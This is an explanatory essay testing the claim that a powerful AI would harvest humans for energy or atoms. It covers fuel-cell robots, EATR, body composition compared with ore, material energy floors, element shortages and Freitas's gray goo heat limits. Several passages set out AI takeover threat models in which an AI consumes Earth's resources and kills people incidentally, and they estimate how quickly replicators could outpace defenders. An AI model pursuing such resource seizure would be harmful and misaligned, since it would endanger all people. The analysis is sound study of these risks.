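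The group's next robots digested their food on board, in microbial fuel cells. Bacteria in these cells break down food in a chamber without oxygen and pass electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water. The process doesn't turn the food's energy into heat first, so the Carnot limit doesn't apply and the process can in theory be very efficient. Schröder, Harnisch and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Waste to value* that one well-studied species keeps about 13 per cent of the energy in its food, which would leave 87 per cent for the circuit before electrical losses.

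*Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, a 780-gram robot powered by eight microbial fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. The experimenters put one dead housefly in each cell. The cells slowly charged a bank of capacitors, which then released enough energy for the robot to roll about two centimetres towards a light, measure the temperature and send the reading by radio.

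*Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, reports that the robot covered 50 centimetres in about six hours in short trials, or 8.3 centimetres an hour. In the long trials, it ran for 11 days on average and 12 at most, and travelled about two metres. The 2006 paper describes the robot as moving roughly every 14 minutes throughout, but the paper's results list 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every hour and three-quarters.

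The team dried and burned flies in a calorimeter, a device that measures heat, and got 88 joules per fly, or about 700 joules for eight flies. The robot used 9.5 joules of this on the long run, a recovery of 1.35 per cent and an average power of 10 microwatts. Similar cells on the laboratory bench recovered 16 per cent of the flies' energy on average and 22 per cent in the best trial. At EcoBot-II's recovery rate, a human body would supply 2.6 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 2,000-watt kettle for about 80 minutes.

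EcoBot-II still needed people to feed it, and they moistened its electrodes every day for the first five days. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) presents a more self-sufficient robot with an artificial gut. The robot moved along a steel track between supplies of sludge and water, and pumped the sludge through a digester into 48 cells arranged in two tiers. Every 24 hours, another pump pushed the undigested remains into a litter tray. The robot ran for seven days before a mechanical failure.

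Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) puts the robot's efficiency at one per cent. The robot had little energy to spare for anything except getting more food. Collecting enough energy to cover the work of collecting it was still an achievement, but the researchers had placed food and water at known points along a track. Finding food in a field, as SlugBot was supposed to do, would have taken much more energy.

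### How good microbial fuel cells have become

The best cells now produce far more power than EcoBot's, but mostly under conditions that a robot or a sewage works could not provide. A February 2026 review by Schröder and colleagues cites a laboratory record of 8.8 watts per square metre of electrode, achieved with bacteria in a solution rich in salts that conduct electricity and keep the acidity steady. The same cell produced 1.34 watts per square metre in a solution closer to domestic wastewater. In 2025, *Elastic Deformation of Cellulose/Lignin‐Based Anode for Rejuvenating Aged Mix‐Cultured Electroactive Biofilms* reported 3.32 watts per square metre from an electrode made of plant materials, twice as much as from ordinary carbon cloth.

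A very different design far exceeds these figures. In *High power density redox-mediated Shewanella microbial flow fuel cells*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pumped bacteria through a porous carbon electrode instead of growing them on its surface, and added a chemical that carried electrons from the bacteria to the electrode.

| Cell | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|
| Flow cell with an added electron carrier (Zhang and colleagues) | 131 |
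| Laboratory record in an ideal solution (Schröder and colleagues) | 8.8 |
| Plant-based electrode, 2025 | 3.32 |
| Record cell in a solution like domestic wastewater | 1.34 |
| Pilot plants of 500 litres or more | no more than 0.1 |

The flow cell's bacteria fed on lactate, a simple substance they digest easily. Its second electrode used ferricyanide, which the reaction uses up, instead of oxygen from the air. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a practical version would need a much better oxygen electrode. Their result shows that bacteria can release electrons quickly, but it does not show that a machine could run for long on whatever food it found.

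Size is the other obstacle, because larger electrodes have more electrical resistance and real wastewater conducts poorly. Performance therefore falls sharply between the laboratory and the pilot plant. At 0.1 watts per square metre, a 1 GW data centre would need 10,000 square kilometres of electrode. Engineers could stack the electrodes to save ground, but they would still have to make all of them. Efficiency also varies widely, from 35 per cent in the best conditions to less than 1 per cent in some reactors that treat wastewater continuously.

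An older method gets more electricity from the same material. Microbes in a sealed tank turn waste into methane, which an engine burns to generate electricity. The whole process converts about 28 per cent of the waste's chemical energy into electricity. Schröder and colleagues estimate that the world's wastewater carries 800 TWh of chemical energy a year, an average of 92 GW. This method would turn that into about 26 GW of electricity, about six times what present wearable devices could collect from everyone's body heat. Cleaning all that water by present methods would take about 20 GW, leaving about 6 GW for other uses.

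### The robot that was supposed to eat corpses

The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) was meant to burn plant matter for power. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project* dates the idea to 2003 and describes a military vehicle that would forage for fuel on long missions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the $850,000 project, and Cyclone Power Technologies supplied the engine. Biodiesel Magazine reported that by July 2009, Cyclone had joined a small furnace to a steam generator and produced enough steam for a six-cylinder, 16-horsepower engine. In the finished vehicle, a robotic arm with a circular saw would cut up branches and feed them into the furnace, and the engine would charge batteries.

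The announcement said that EATR would extract energy from "biomass in the environment". The Register (2009) traces the rumour that followed to this vague phrase, which could cover anything within the robot's reach, including people. Within days, headlines included "Dawn of the corpse-eating robots?", quoted in *Company Says No 'Flesh-Eating' Ground Drones* (2009). Cyclone replied that the robot was "strictly vegetarian" and would run on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips. According to Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist*, both companies also pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime.

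These statements were about design and law, but a furnace of this kind could physically have burned flesh that was dry enough. Scientific American reports that when the makers gave their assurance, they were still developing the software to tell plant matter from other things and had yet to show the furnace and engine powering a vehicle. They planned a prototype for 2011 and a working system for 2012 or 2013. Robotic Technology Inc. still lists EATR as a current project that is "advancing toward" commercial use.

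EATR's planned performance shows why a corpse would have been poor fuel. According to Biodiesel Magazine, the developers estimated that 3 to 12 pounds of dry vegetation would produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity, which implies an efficiency of roughly 4 to 15 per cent. That is several times better than EcoBot-II, though well below a power station. The developers expected 150 pounds of vegetation, about the weight of an adult, to take the vehicle 100 miles. Dry plants of that weight hold about 1.2 GJ, compared with 0.7 GJ for a human body. At the same efficiency, a body would have taken EATR less than 60 miles, and the robot would have had to dry it first.

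## Living bodies and the Earth's crust as raw material

A machine that had no use for people as fuel might still have a use for the atoms in their bodies. Everything else on Earth is made of atoms too, so whether bodies would be a useful source depends on which atoms they contain, how many there are and how hard they are to extract.

A 70-kilogram adult is mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, much of it in the form of water. The body also contains nitrogen, calcium and phosphorus, and about half a kilogram of potassium, sulphur, sodium, chlorine and magnesium combined. All the other elements together weigh about 10 grams, including the iron, silicon, copper and aluminium that machines depend on. The table compares a tonne of people with a tonne of average rock from the Earth's crust.

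| Element | In a 70 kg body | In a tonne of people | In a tonne of crust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 45 kg | 640 kg | 460 kg |
| Carbon | 13 kg | 190 kg | 0.2 kg |
| Hydrogen | 7 kg | 100 kg | 1.4 kg |
| Nitrogen | 1.8 kg | 26 kg | 0.02 kg |
| Calcium | 1.0 kg | 14 kg | 42 kg |
| Phosphorus | 0.8 kg | 11 kg | 1 kg |
| Iron | 4.2 g | 60 g | 56 kg |
| Silicon | 1 g | 14 g | 280 kg |
| Copper | 0.07 g | 1 g | 60 g |
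| Aluminium | 0.06 g | 0.9 g | 82 kg |
| Tin | 0.02 g | 0.3 g | 2 g |
| Nickel | 0.015 g | 0.2 g | 84 g |

Bodies contain far more carbon and nitrogen per tonne than rock does, but far less useful metal. Ordinary rock holds about 900 times as much iron per tonne as people do, 60 times as much copper and more than 90,000 times as much aluminium.

AI hardware needs a lot of copper. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese language models, estimates how much material the project used up in its Nvidia processors. Ten training runs accounted for 307 grams of copper, mostly in the processors' heatsinks, along with 10 grams of iron, 4.5 of tin, 3 of silicon and 2.5 of nickel. Supplying that much copper would take more than 4,000 human bodies, while the silicon would take three. The three base models the project built on accounted for another 106 kilograms of copper, as much as 1.5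 million people contain.

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists cobalt, lithium, tantalum and rare earths among the materials in AI hardware. The bodies of eight billion people contain about 18 tonnes of cobalt in total, enough for the batteries of a few thousand electric cars.

### How much matter people amount to

All people together weigh 0.43 billion tonnes, according to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025). The average person weighs only 54 kilograms because many people are children. The world made 1.8 billion tonnes of steel in 2025 (GMK Center, 2026), enough to match the mass of humanity in under three months. Cement plants make roughly 4 billion tonnes a year and match it in less than six weeks. The iron in all human bodies weighs about 26,000 tonnes, and steelworks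 produce that much steel in eight minutes.

People are also a tiny part of the living world by mass. Rosenberg and colleagues put the mass of bacteria and other single-celled organisms without a nucleus at about 200 billion tonnes. The dry mass of all living things is about 1,100 billion tonnes, mostly trees, and people account for roughly one part in 6,000 of this. Buildings, roads and other human-made objects now weigh about as much as all life. *The mother of all battles*, a review article, reports that this human-made mass grows each week by about the combined body weight of everyone alive.

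The Earth's crust weighs about 65 billion times as much as humanity. A cube of rock 540 metres on a side would weigh as much as all eight billion people, and miners have removed several times that mass from a single pit, the Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah.

Bodies seem most useful as a source of carbon, since the molecular machines Yudkowsky had in mind might be made largely of it. All people together contain only 80 million tonnes of carbon, less than the carbon in a week's output from coal mines.

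### Bodies as ore, or everything in reach

The comparison of masses rules out the literal reading of Yudkowsky's sentence, in which machines would seek out human bodies as a valuable source of material. Defenders of the sentence usually mean that an AI would use everything it could reach, including people.

Bostrom made this argument nine years before Yudkowsky's chapter appeared. In March 1999, Billy Brown wrote on a mailing list that he couldn't see a superintelligent machine worrying about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom (1999) replied that if the machine would be even slightly better off with those atoms, everyone could die unless its makers had ensured that it was ethical. Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms, writing that leaving people alive "represents an opportunity cost" (quoted in Caplan, 2016).

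Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would have reason to harvest the living world if doing so yielded more energy than it took, even if the Sun holds more, because the AI "can just harvest both". He also answers the objection that people haven't turned all cows into spare parts. He argues that people lack the skill to reassemble those parts into anything more useful to them than a cow, and that a more capable AI might have that skill.

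Soares guesses from memory that burning a square metre of the living world would give about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. His guess is close for land. The dry mass of all life, at about 18 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, holds 2 × 10²² joules, or 130 MJ per square metre of land, while a day's sunlight brings about 17 MJ. Burning a forest would therefore be worthwhile for a machine that needed energy quickly, even if it was going to cover the same ground with solar panels.

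But the test ignores what else the machinery could be doing. A robot that spends an hour collecting bodies can't spend that hour in a mine. While robots are scarce, an AI gains most by using them on the richest sources of material, and human bodies are among the poorest. Using both makes sense only when there are more robots than good ore, timber and scrap for them to work on. By then, the machines would probably have cleared the farmland, and most people would have starved.

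Yudkowsky and Soares describe much the same order of events on their book's website. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, people die incidentally, "just by being at ground zero", because the AI's projects all begin on Earth. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* adds that an AI would lose time if it chose not to use up the Earth. Humanity's small mass doesn't undermine either argument, but both require machines that can process matter on the scale of a planet, and that capacity depends on what it takes to turn rock into metal.

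### The least energy a material can take

The embodied energy of a material is the energy people use to produce a kilogram of it. Its Gibbs floor is the thermodynamic minimum energy needed to make it from the feedstock found in nature, whatever the technology.

Iron shows how to calculate it. The ore hematite is Fe₂O₃, two atoms of iron bound to three of oxygen. Splitting one mole of it into iron and oxygen at room temperature takes at least 742 kilojoules of work, a figure that chemists look up in standard tables of Gibbs free energy. That mole contains 0.112 kilograms of iron, so the floor is

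742 kJ ÷ 0.112 kg ≈ 6.6 MJ per kilogram.

The same calculation gives 29 MJ per kilogram for aluminium, because aluminium holds on to oxygen much more tightly.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving who has a doctorate in physics, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots will multiply quickly once AI can do human mental work. As part of this work, he compared the embodied energy of 123 materials with their Gibbs floors. Most of the floors lie between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram. His figures for six materials show how much the gap between embodied energy and the Gibbs floor varies.

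| Material | Present energy (MJ/kg) | Gibbs floor (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polypropylene, a common plastic | 28 | 16 |
| Silicon for power switches | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Thin protective film of aluminium oxide | 200 | 0.02 |

The figure for aluminium understates smelters' efficiency because it includes the heat that power stations lose in generating the smelters' electricity. Measured by the energy that enters the plant, the best iron and aluminium producers use within about a factor of two of the theoretical minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. An AI that redesigned every steelworks could save at most about half the energy. Computing has far more room for improvement, at least 30,000-fold on cautious assumptions, so a more intelligent designer would gain much more from better chips than from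 better steelworks.

Actual energy use is still far above the theoretical minimum when the difficulty is the form of the material. Aluminium oxide is common in nature, so making it takes almost no energy, but depositing it as a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick takes much more. Copper's theoretical minimum is negative because its ores usually contain sulphur, and turning that sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. In principle a copper works could supply energy, but in practice producing copper takes nearly three times as much energy per kilogram as producing steel, because so little of the ore is copper.

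### Why concentration matters more than abundance

Miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, which means the ore is about 0.5 per cent metal. Thermodynamics sets only a low price for separating the two. The least work needed to extract a dilute element from a mixture is approximately

*W* = *RT*(ln(1/*x*) + 1) per mole,

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature in kelvins and *x* the fraction of the atoms that belong to the element. In this ore, about one atom in 600 is copper, and the formula gives 0.3 MJ per kilogram. In average crust it is one atom in 50,000, yet the ideal work rises only to 0.5 MJ, because it depends on the logarithm of the dilution.

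The actual work rises in direct proportion to the amount of rock processed. Crushing and grinding take around 60 MJ per tonne of rock, so if 200 tonnes of ore yield a tonne of copper, they take 12 MJ per kilogram of copper. Average crust contains 60 grams of copper per tonne, so producing a tonne of copper from it would require grinding nearly 17,000 tonnes of rock, or 1,000 MJ per kilogram. Grinding alone might not be enough. In good ore, the copper sits in separate mineral grains that come loose when the rock is ground, but in ordinary rock much of it is scattered through the crystals of other minerals, which a plant would have to dissolve.

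Cerium, a rare earth, is about as common in the crust as copper, but geological processes have concentrated it in fewer places, and it occurs mixed with other rare earths that are chemically almost identical. Falling ore grades were among the causes of production problems at several American copper mines in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's *Copper* (2026).

By this measure, human bodies are a very poor ore. A tonne of copper can be extracted from 200 tonnes of rock, which one large mining truck can carry. The same amount of copper would take about 14 million people. Burning the bodies would concentrate the metal, but an adult leaves about three kilograms of ash, which contains 24 grams of copper per tonne, less than ordinary rock. Phosphorus is an exception, since the ash is mostly calcium phosphate and contains about as much phosphorus per tonne as good phosphate rock. Machines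 require little phosphorus, though some batteries use it, and mines produce as much in about two months as all living people contain.

Scrap would be the best source of metal for a machine, because people have already spent the energy to refine it. Rosenberg and colleagues put the mass of the world's 1.3 billion cars at about 2 billion tonnes, nearly five times the mass of all people. Most of that is steel, and a typical car holds around 20 kilograms of copper, as much as 280,000 people. An AI short of metal would have good reason to strip cars, buildings and power lines long before it turned to human bodies, though this would still harm people who needed the power lines.

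### Which elements would run short

Binder also calculated how much of each element a very large solar power system would need. His design uses panels of thin plastic film, iron-based batteries and long power lines, built to last only a year so that they use little material. At 18 terawatts (TW), the system would supply nearly as much power as the world uses now, and at 6,000 TW it would cover all the land on Earth. He compared the amounts needed with known reserves, taking most of the reserve figures from the US Geological Survey's *Mineral commodity summaries 2026*. The last column shows those reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

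| Element | Needed for 18 TW (million tonnes) | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Known reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
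| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Binder concludes that iodine and caesium would run short around 100 TW and tin near 1,000 TW. He expects copper to become a limit only when panels cover most of the land, but by his own figures the limit would probably come sooner. Covering less than a fifth of the land would use up the known copper reserves, and covering little more than a quarter would use up the 1,500 million tonnes he lists as resources.

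Reserves are a poor measure of how much of a material the Earth contains. They include only deposits that miners have found and can profitably work with present methods, while resources also include deposits that might become workable later. Both figures can grow as prices rise and exploration continues. Iodine resources are at least 90 billion tonnes, more than 10,000 times the reserves, because they include the iodine in seawater.

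Some scarce materials can also be replaced with more common ones. Caesium is used only in the light-absorbing layer, and Binder thinks designs without it should be possible. Aluminium already replaces copper in long-distance power lines and is more than 1,000 times as common in the crust. Ordinary solar cells use silicon, which is even more common than aluminium. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, which introduces an interview with Binder, lists why a shortage of raw materials "isn't a hard barrier" as one of its topics.

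That is convincing as a claim about what is eventually possible, but less so for a fast expansion. The system would grow from caesium's limit to copper's in only about four doublings. If it doubled every year, engineers and miners would have about four years to replace or find new supplies of caesium, iodine, tin and nickel, one after another. Getting enough iodine from the sea for 1,000 TW would mean processing about 1.4 million cubic kilometres of water, a thousandth of the ocean. Seaweed might be a useful source, since kelp concentrates iodine so strongly that nineteenth-century manufacturers extracted it from kelp ash.

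Substitutes often have drawbacks, and some fail entirely. Binder's power converters use ordinary silicon switches because silicon carbide, the better material, grows too slowly. Using silicon makes the converters' magnetic cores about 2.7 times heavier. Silicon panels need no caesium or iodine but take far longer to generate the energy used to make them. Manufacturers still make titanium by an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

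Because the panels have a short life, recycling losses would also add up quickly. If recycling lost 5 per cent of the tin every year, half the original stock would be gone in under 14 years, and mines would have to replace it just to keep the system the same size. Trade restrictions can also cause shortages. China has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which some chips use, since 2023.

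### Robots that absorb parts of other robots

Engineers at Columbia University have built robots that can grow, but only by taking in finished robot parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in July 2025, describes a module called the Truss Link, a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at both ends let it join other links at almost any angle.

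A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links started on a sloping, carpeted track. Three formed a triangle and three formed a star, and the two shapes joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a small ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

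The extra link made the robot 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope. The robot's steps became about a quarter shorter, but each took 16 seconds instead of 36, so it covered roughly 18 centimetres a minute instead of 11. Its speed varied much more, and it tended to veer off course. In another trial, a robot dropped a link whose battery was low and picked up a replacement. A tetrahedron also lifted six other links into position so that they could form a second tetrahedron. This worked in three of the ten attempts made after the team had settled on a suitable platform.

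A human operator controlled all of this from a keyboard. The team made 37 attempts to fold the diamond into a tetrahedron while adjusting the track, then succeeded on the sixth attempt after the final adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs of 20 minutes each, links that moved at random never formed a tetrahedron. Wyder and colleagues reason that longer simulations would eventually produce one, so the links could "grow" without control. Given zero successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run could be as high as about one in 700, but it could also be too small to matter.

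The university announced the work as *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, but the robots attached parts without breaking them down. The team's definition of robot metabolism requires a robot to grow without outside machinery but lets people supply energy and ready-made modules. Each link came with charged batteries, motors, electronics and neodymium magnets, and its materials cost more than $200. To make a link from rock, a machine would have to separate neodymium from the other rare earths in its ore, reduce it to metal and press it into magnets. It would also need very pure silicon for the controller, copper wire for the motors and chemicals for the batteries. The seven links that crawled weighed about two kilograms in total, and suppliers had already done all of this processing for them.

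## Self-replicating machines that would consume the biosphere

The most extreme version of the raw-material claim involves machines that need no suppliers. They would live in the open, digest plants and animals, and use the carbon to build copies of themselves, which would do the same. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology", warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Readers came to call this the gray goo problem.

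Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a much wider public in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He quoted Drexler's warning and argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share a danger that bombs don't pose, because they can copy themselves. Joy thought gray goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident", and he expected the enabling breakthrough within about 20 years.

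Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to quantify the threat in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He calls the consumption of the biosphere by self-replicating machines "ecophagy." He analyzes what would slow the machines down and concludes that people would have time to respond. His paper is still the most detailed treatment of the subject, but its main result is weaker than it looks.

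### Copying, spreading and feeding

Freitas estimates that the smallest machine able to live on wild biomass would contain about 70 million atoms, roughly as many as the smallest living cell, and would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If the machines grew continuously at the 100-second rate, their mass would double every 69 seconds. After 109 doublings, or about two hours, the descendants of a single machine would contain all the carbon in the living world. Freitas treats two hours as a theoretical minimum because it ignores all other limits on the machines.

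Distance is one obstacle, since machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take almost a month to reach the far side of the Earth. Freitas doesn't count dispersal as a firm limit, because an outbreak that began in many places at once would spread around the world sooner.

The machines would have plenty of carbon and energy at first, because living matter, unlike rock, supplies both. They wouldn't run out of oxygen either, since burning the entire biosphere would use up only half a per cent of the oxygen in the air.

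Replicators could also run short of other elements, such as sulphur. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contain 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, whereas the human body, which he uses to represent living matter, contains 0.2 per cent. He calculates that waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, which would stretch the two hours to three and a half days. Unless the machines gathered more sulphur from soil or seawater, those containing 4 per cent could reach only about a twentieth of the mass of all life. A different design might need less sulphur, so this limit does not apply to replicators in general.

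The biosphere also regrows, and Freitas estimates that machines would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of it a year to outpace regrowth. If converting each kilogram released 100 MJ of heat, as he assumes, the machines would give off between 60 and 1,600 TW. That is at least three times the world's present energy use, so even slow consumption of the biosphere would be hard to hide.

### The heat calculation

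Freitas considers waste heat the tightest limit on a fast takeover. His calculation has four steps.

1. Living things contain an estimated 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of their weight, including water, so the biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.
2. Building carbon-rich products by ordinary chemical steps would release about 100 MJ of heat per kilogram, according to an estimate by Drexler. For the whole biosphere, this comes to 5 × 10²³ joules, or about 800 years of the world's present energy use.
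3. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. In Freitas's model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the surface starts at 8 °C. At 27 °C, it would radiate 52,000 TW more than it receives from the Sun.
4. Dividing the heat by this rate gives the shortest possible time:

5 × 10²³ J ÷ 5.2 × 10¹⁶ W ≈ 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months.

If the machines kept the warming to 4 °C, the Earth could shed only about 10,000 TW of extra heat, and the conversion would take about 20 months, which is Freitas's best-known result. For the hotter case he gives seven months, because he assigns the whole biosphere's heat to the last doubling and then adds time for the earlier doublings. The total should be nearer four months, because the Earth sheds heat at a fixed rate at a given temperature.

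The table shows how the conversion time depends on temperature and on the heat released per kilogram. The figures are from Freitas, converted from seconds. He labels them as times for the last doubling, but they are better read as times for the whole conversion because they include all the heat released.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C warmer) | 19 months | 2 months | 6 days |
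| 27 °C (19 °C warmer) | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 47 °C (39 °C warmer) | 6 weeks | 5 days | 11 hours |
| 100 °C (92 °C warmer) | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |

Freitas concludes that machines that consumed the biosphere quickly would heat the planet enough for people to notice, while slower ones would leave time to stop them. He chose 4 °C because he thought it was about the smallest warming that climatologists would detect immediately.

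The limit also depends on where the heat goes. Freitas calculates that burning the biosphere would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01 °C if all the heat spread evenly through them. He argues that it wouldn't spread evenly, because the machines would sit among the plants they were consuming, and wood and still air conduct heat poorly.

### Changing one assumption

The times in the table are proportional to the heat released per kilogram, so cutting that figure from 100 MJ to 10 MJ, with everything else unchanged, shortens four months to 12 days. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing lists where people discussed the paper, applied the same cut to Freitas's estimate of seven months and got about three weeks. Finney saw no reason to assume that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants, which by Freitas's own figures use 38 MJ for each kilogram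 of carbon they fix. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram was possible in theory. Freitas had already written that nobody had a design that could achieve this, and that early machines would be crude.

Robert Bradbury (2000), who had commented on drafts of the paper, defended the higher figure in a reply to Finney. He argued that efficient chemistry has to be slow, and said he knew of no process that was both efficient and fast. The gut bacterium *E. coli* is a partial counterexample. It can double in 20 minutes on sugar while releasing very roughly 10 to 20 MJ per kilogram of dry cells, although sugar is far easier to digest than wood. Speed also matters less than Bradbury implies, because heat limits the rate of copying by the end. In the 12-day case the last doubling takes about six days, so a machine that needed a day to copy itself would be fast enough at that stage. His point is stronger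 for the early stages, since 109 doublings at one a day would take over three months.

A stronger reason to doubt Freitas's use of the 100 MJ figure is that he applies it to every kilogram of biomass, while Drexler estimated it for a kilogram of finished product. Freitas expects no more than 23 per cent of the biomass to become machines. Applying the figure only to the machines reduces the energy needed to 1.2 × 10²³ joules, and the conversion at 27 °C then takes just under four weeks.

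Conservation of energy supports the same conclusion, because machines that lived on biomass alone could not produce as much heat as Freitas assumes. He calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat in his main calculation. The rest would have to come from another source. The obvious one is sunlight, but most of that would have turned into heat anyway.

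His estimate of the fuel is probably too high as well. He took 1,100 billion tonnes to be the mass of the carbon in living things, but that is the current estimate for all their dry matter. Burning that much dry matter would release about 2 × 10²² joules, which the Earth could shed in under five days at 27 °C.

If the machines tolerate severe warming, the heat limit would therefore allow them to consume the biosphere in days or weeks rather than many months, but not in two hours. An outbreak that began in one place would take a month to cross the globe, which would be the tighter limit.

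### Killing without converting

Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that even if all of Freitas's figures were right, the machines would not have to convert everything they destroyed. If they turned 10 per cent of the biomass into copies and only broke up the other 90 per cent, they would release about a tenth of the heat and could spread about ten times faster, taking two months instead of 20.

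McCluskey's figure of 10 per cent is only illustrative, and breaking up the remainder would also take some energy. But he is right that the relevant limit for people is how long the machines would take to kill enough of the biosphere, whereas Freitas calculates how long they would take to turn it into more machines. McCluskey says calculating that time would require an estimate of the least energy needed to disable a kilogram of living matter, which neither he nor Freitas supplies.

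People would also be in danger long before the end of either process. Most human food comes from a few crops, which are a tiny part of the biosphere by mass. In the faster rows of the table, the heat alone would be a disaster, because an average warming of 19 °C would ruin most farming whatever the machines consumed. Freitas's limit is based on the temperature at which the machines could work, not the temperature people could survive.

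### Whether a warning would help

Freitas's reassuring conclusion depends on people being able to stop the machines once they detect them. Finney thought detection would be easy, since people would notice the loss of New York even if the global temperature had risen by less than four degrees. The heat would also be easy to detect. A warming of 4 °C in Freitas's model requires about 20 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and satellites can already detect changes of less than one watt per square metre.

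However, the months of warning described in the paper would come only when defenders already faced tens of millions of tonnes of machines. At 27 °C, heat begins to slow the machines only when they weigh about 50 million tonnes. By Freitas's figures, they would grow from one kilogram to that mass in about 41 minutes. A real outbreak would take longer to reach that mass, because it would overheat its surroundings and have to travel to find more material to consume.

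Freitas proposes swarms of defensive nanomachines, including a system that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney's main objection is that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the attackers in the paper are less efficient than green plants, so anyone able to build the defence could have built the attackers much earlier.

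Bradbury answered that the defence could begin with simple tools. Satellites can look for unusual heat and gases, and destroying a complicated machine takes less energy than building one, so stockpiled radiation weapons might be enough. McCluskey was less confident, and gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of threats that early detection does not stop. Joy objected that a shield of defensive nanomachines seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

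Finney's argument about timing is stronger than Bradbury's. Bradbury assumes that defenders and attackers would have equally advanced technology, but that would be true only if someone had funded the defence before the threat existed. Bradbury concedes that 20 months would make little difference without preparation.

Machines that ran on sunlight would be harder to detect by their heat, but light would limit their growth. Freitas considers a population that covers the land, builds itself from rock and turns 30 per cent of the sunlight it catches into useful power. It would take about 2.6 years to reach the mass of the biosphere. Airborne machines would grow exponentially only until they covered the sky and began to shade one another. They would go from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight to covering the sky in only three and a half hours, while Freitas's proposed clean-up would take about 24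 hours to filter the air once. Dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but this example casts doubt on his claim that every scenario leaves time for defence.

### What bacteria show

Nature already contains self-replicating machines, and none has turned the biosphere into copies of itself. If a single bacterium and its descendants doubled every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the biosphere in about a day and a half. Growth stops long before that because bacteria run out of food, poison themselves with their own waste, and meet viruses, predators and competitors. The fastest-growing ones can digest only certain substances and need the right temperature and acidity. Freitas also cites plankton in the open ocean, where a lack of iron limits growth despite plentiful light, water and carbon.

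Bradbury concluded more broadly that no single species has ever taken over the living world. This is good evidence that a fast doubling time is, by itself, a poor guide to how far a replicator could spread. Early growth shows only how quickly it could reach its next limit.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about artificial machines. Bacteria, their food and their enemies evolved together, so most living things have some defence against being eaten. A machine made of a diamond-like material would have no natural predators at first, and no organism would have evolved a defence against it. Something similar happens on a small scale when a disease reaches a new continent. In the first half of the twentieth century, an Asian fungus killed several billion American chestnut trees, which had little resistance to it. The fungus did not kill the rest of the forest, because it was suited to only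 a few kinds of tree.

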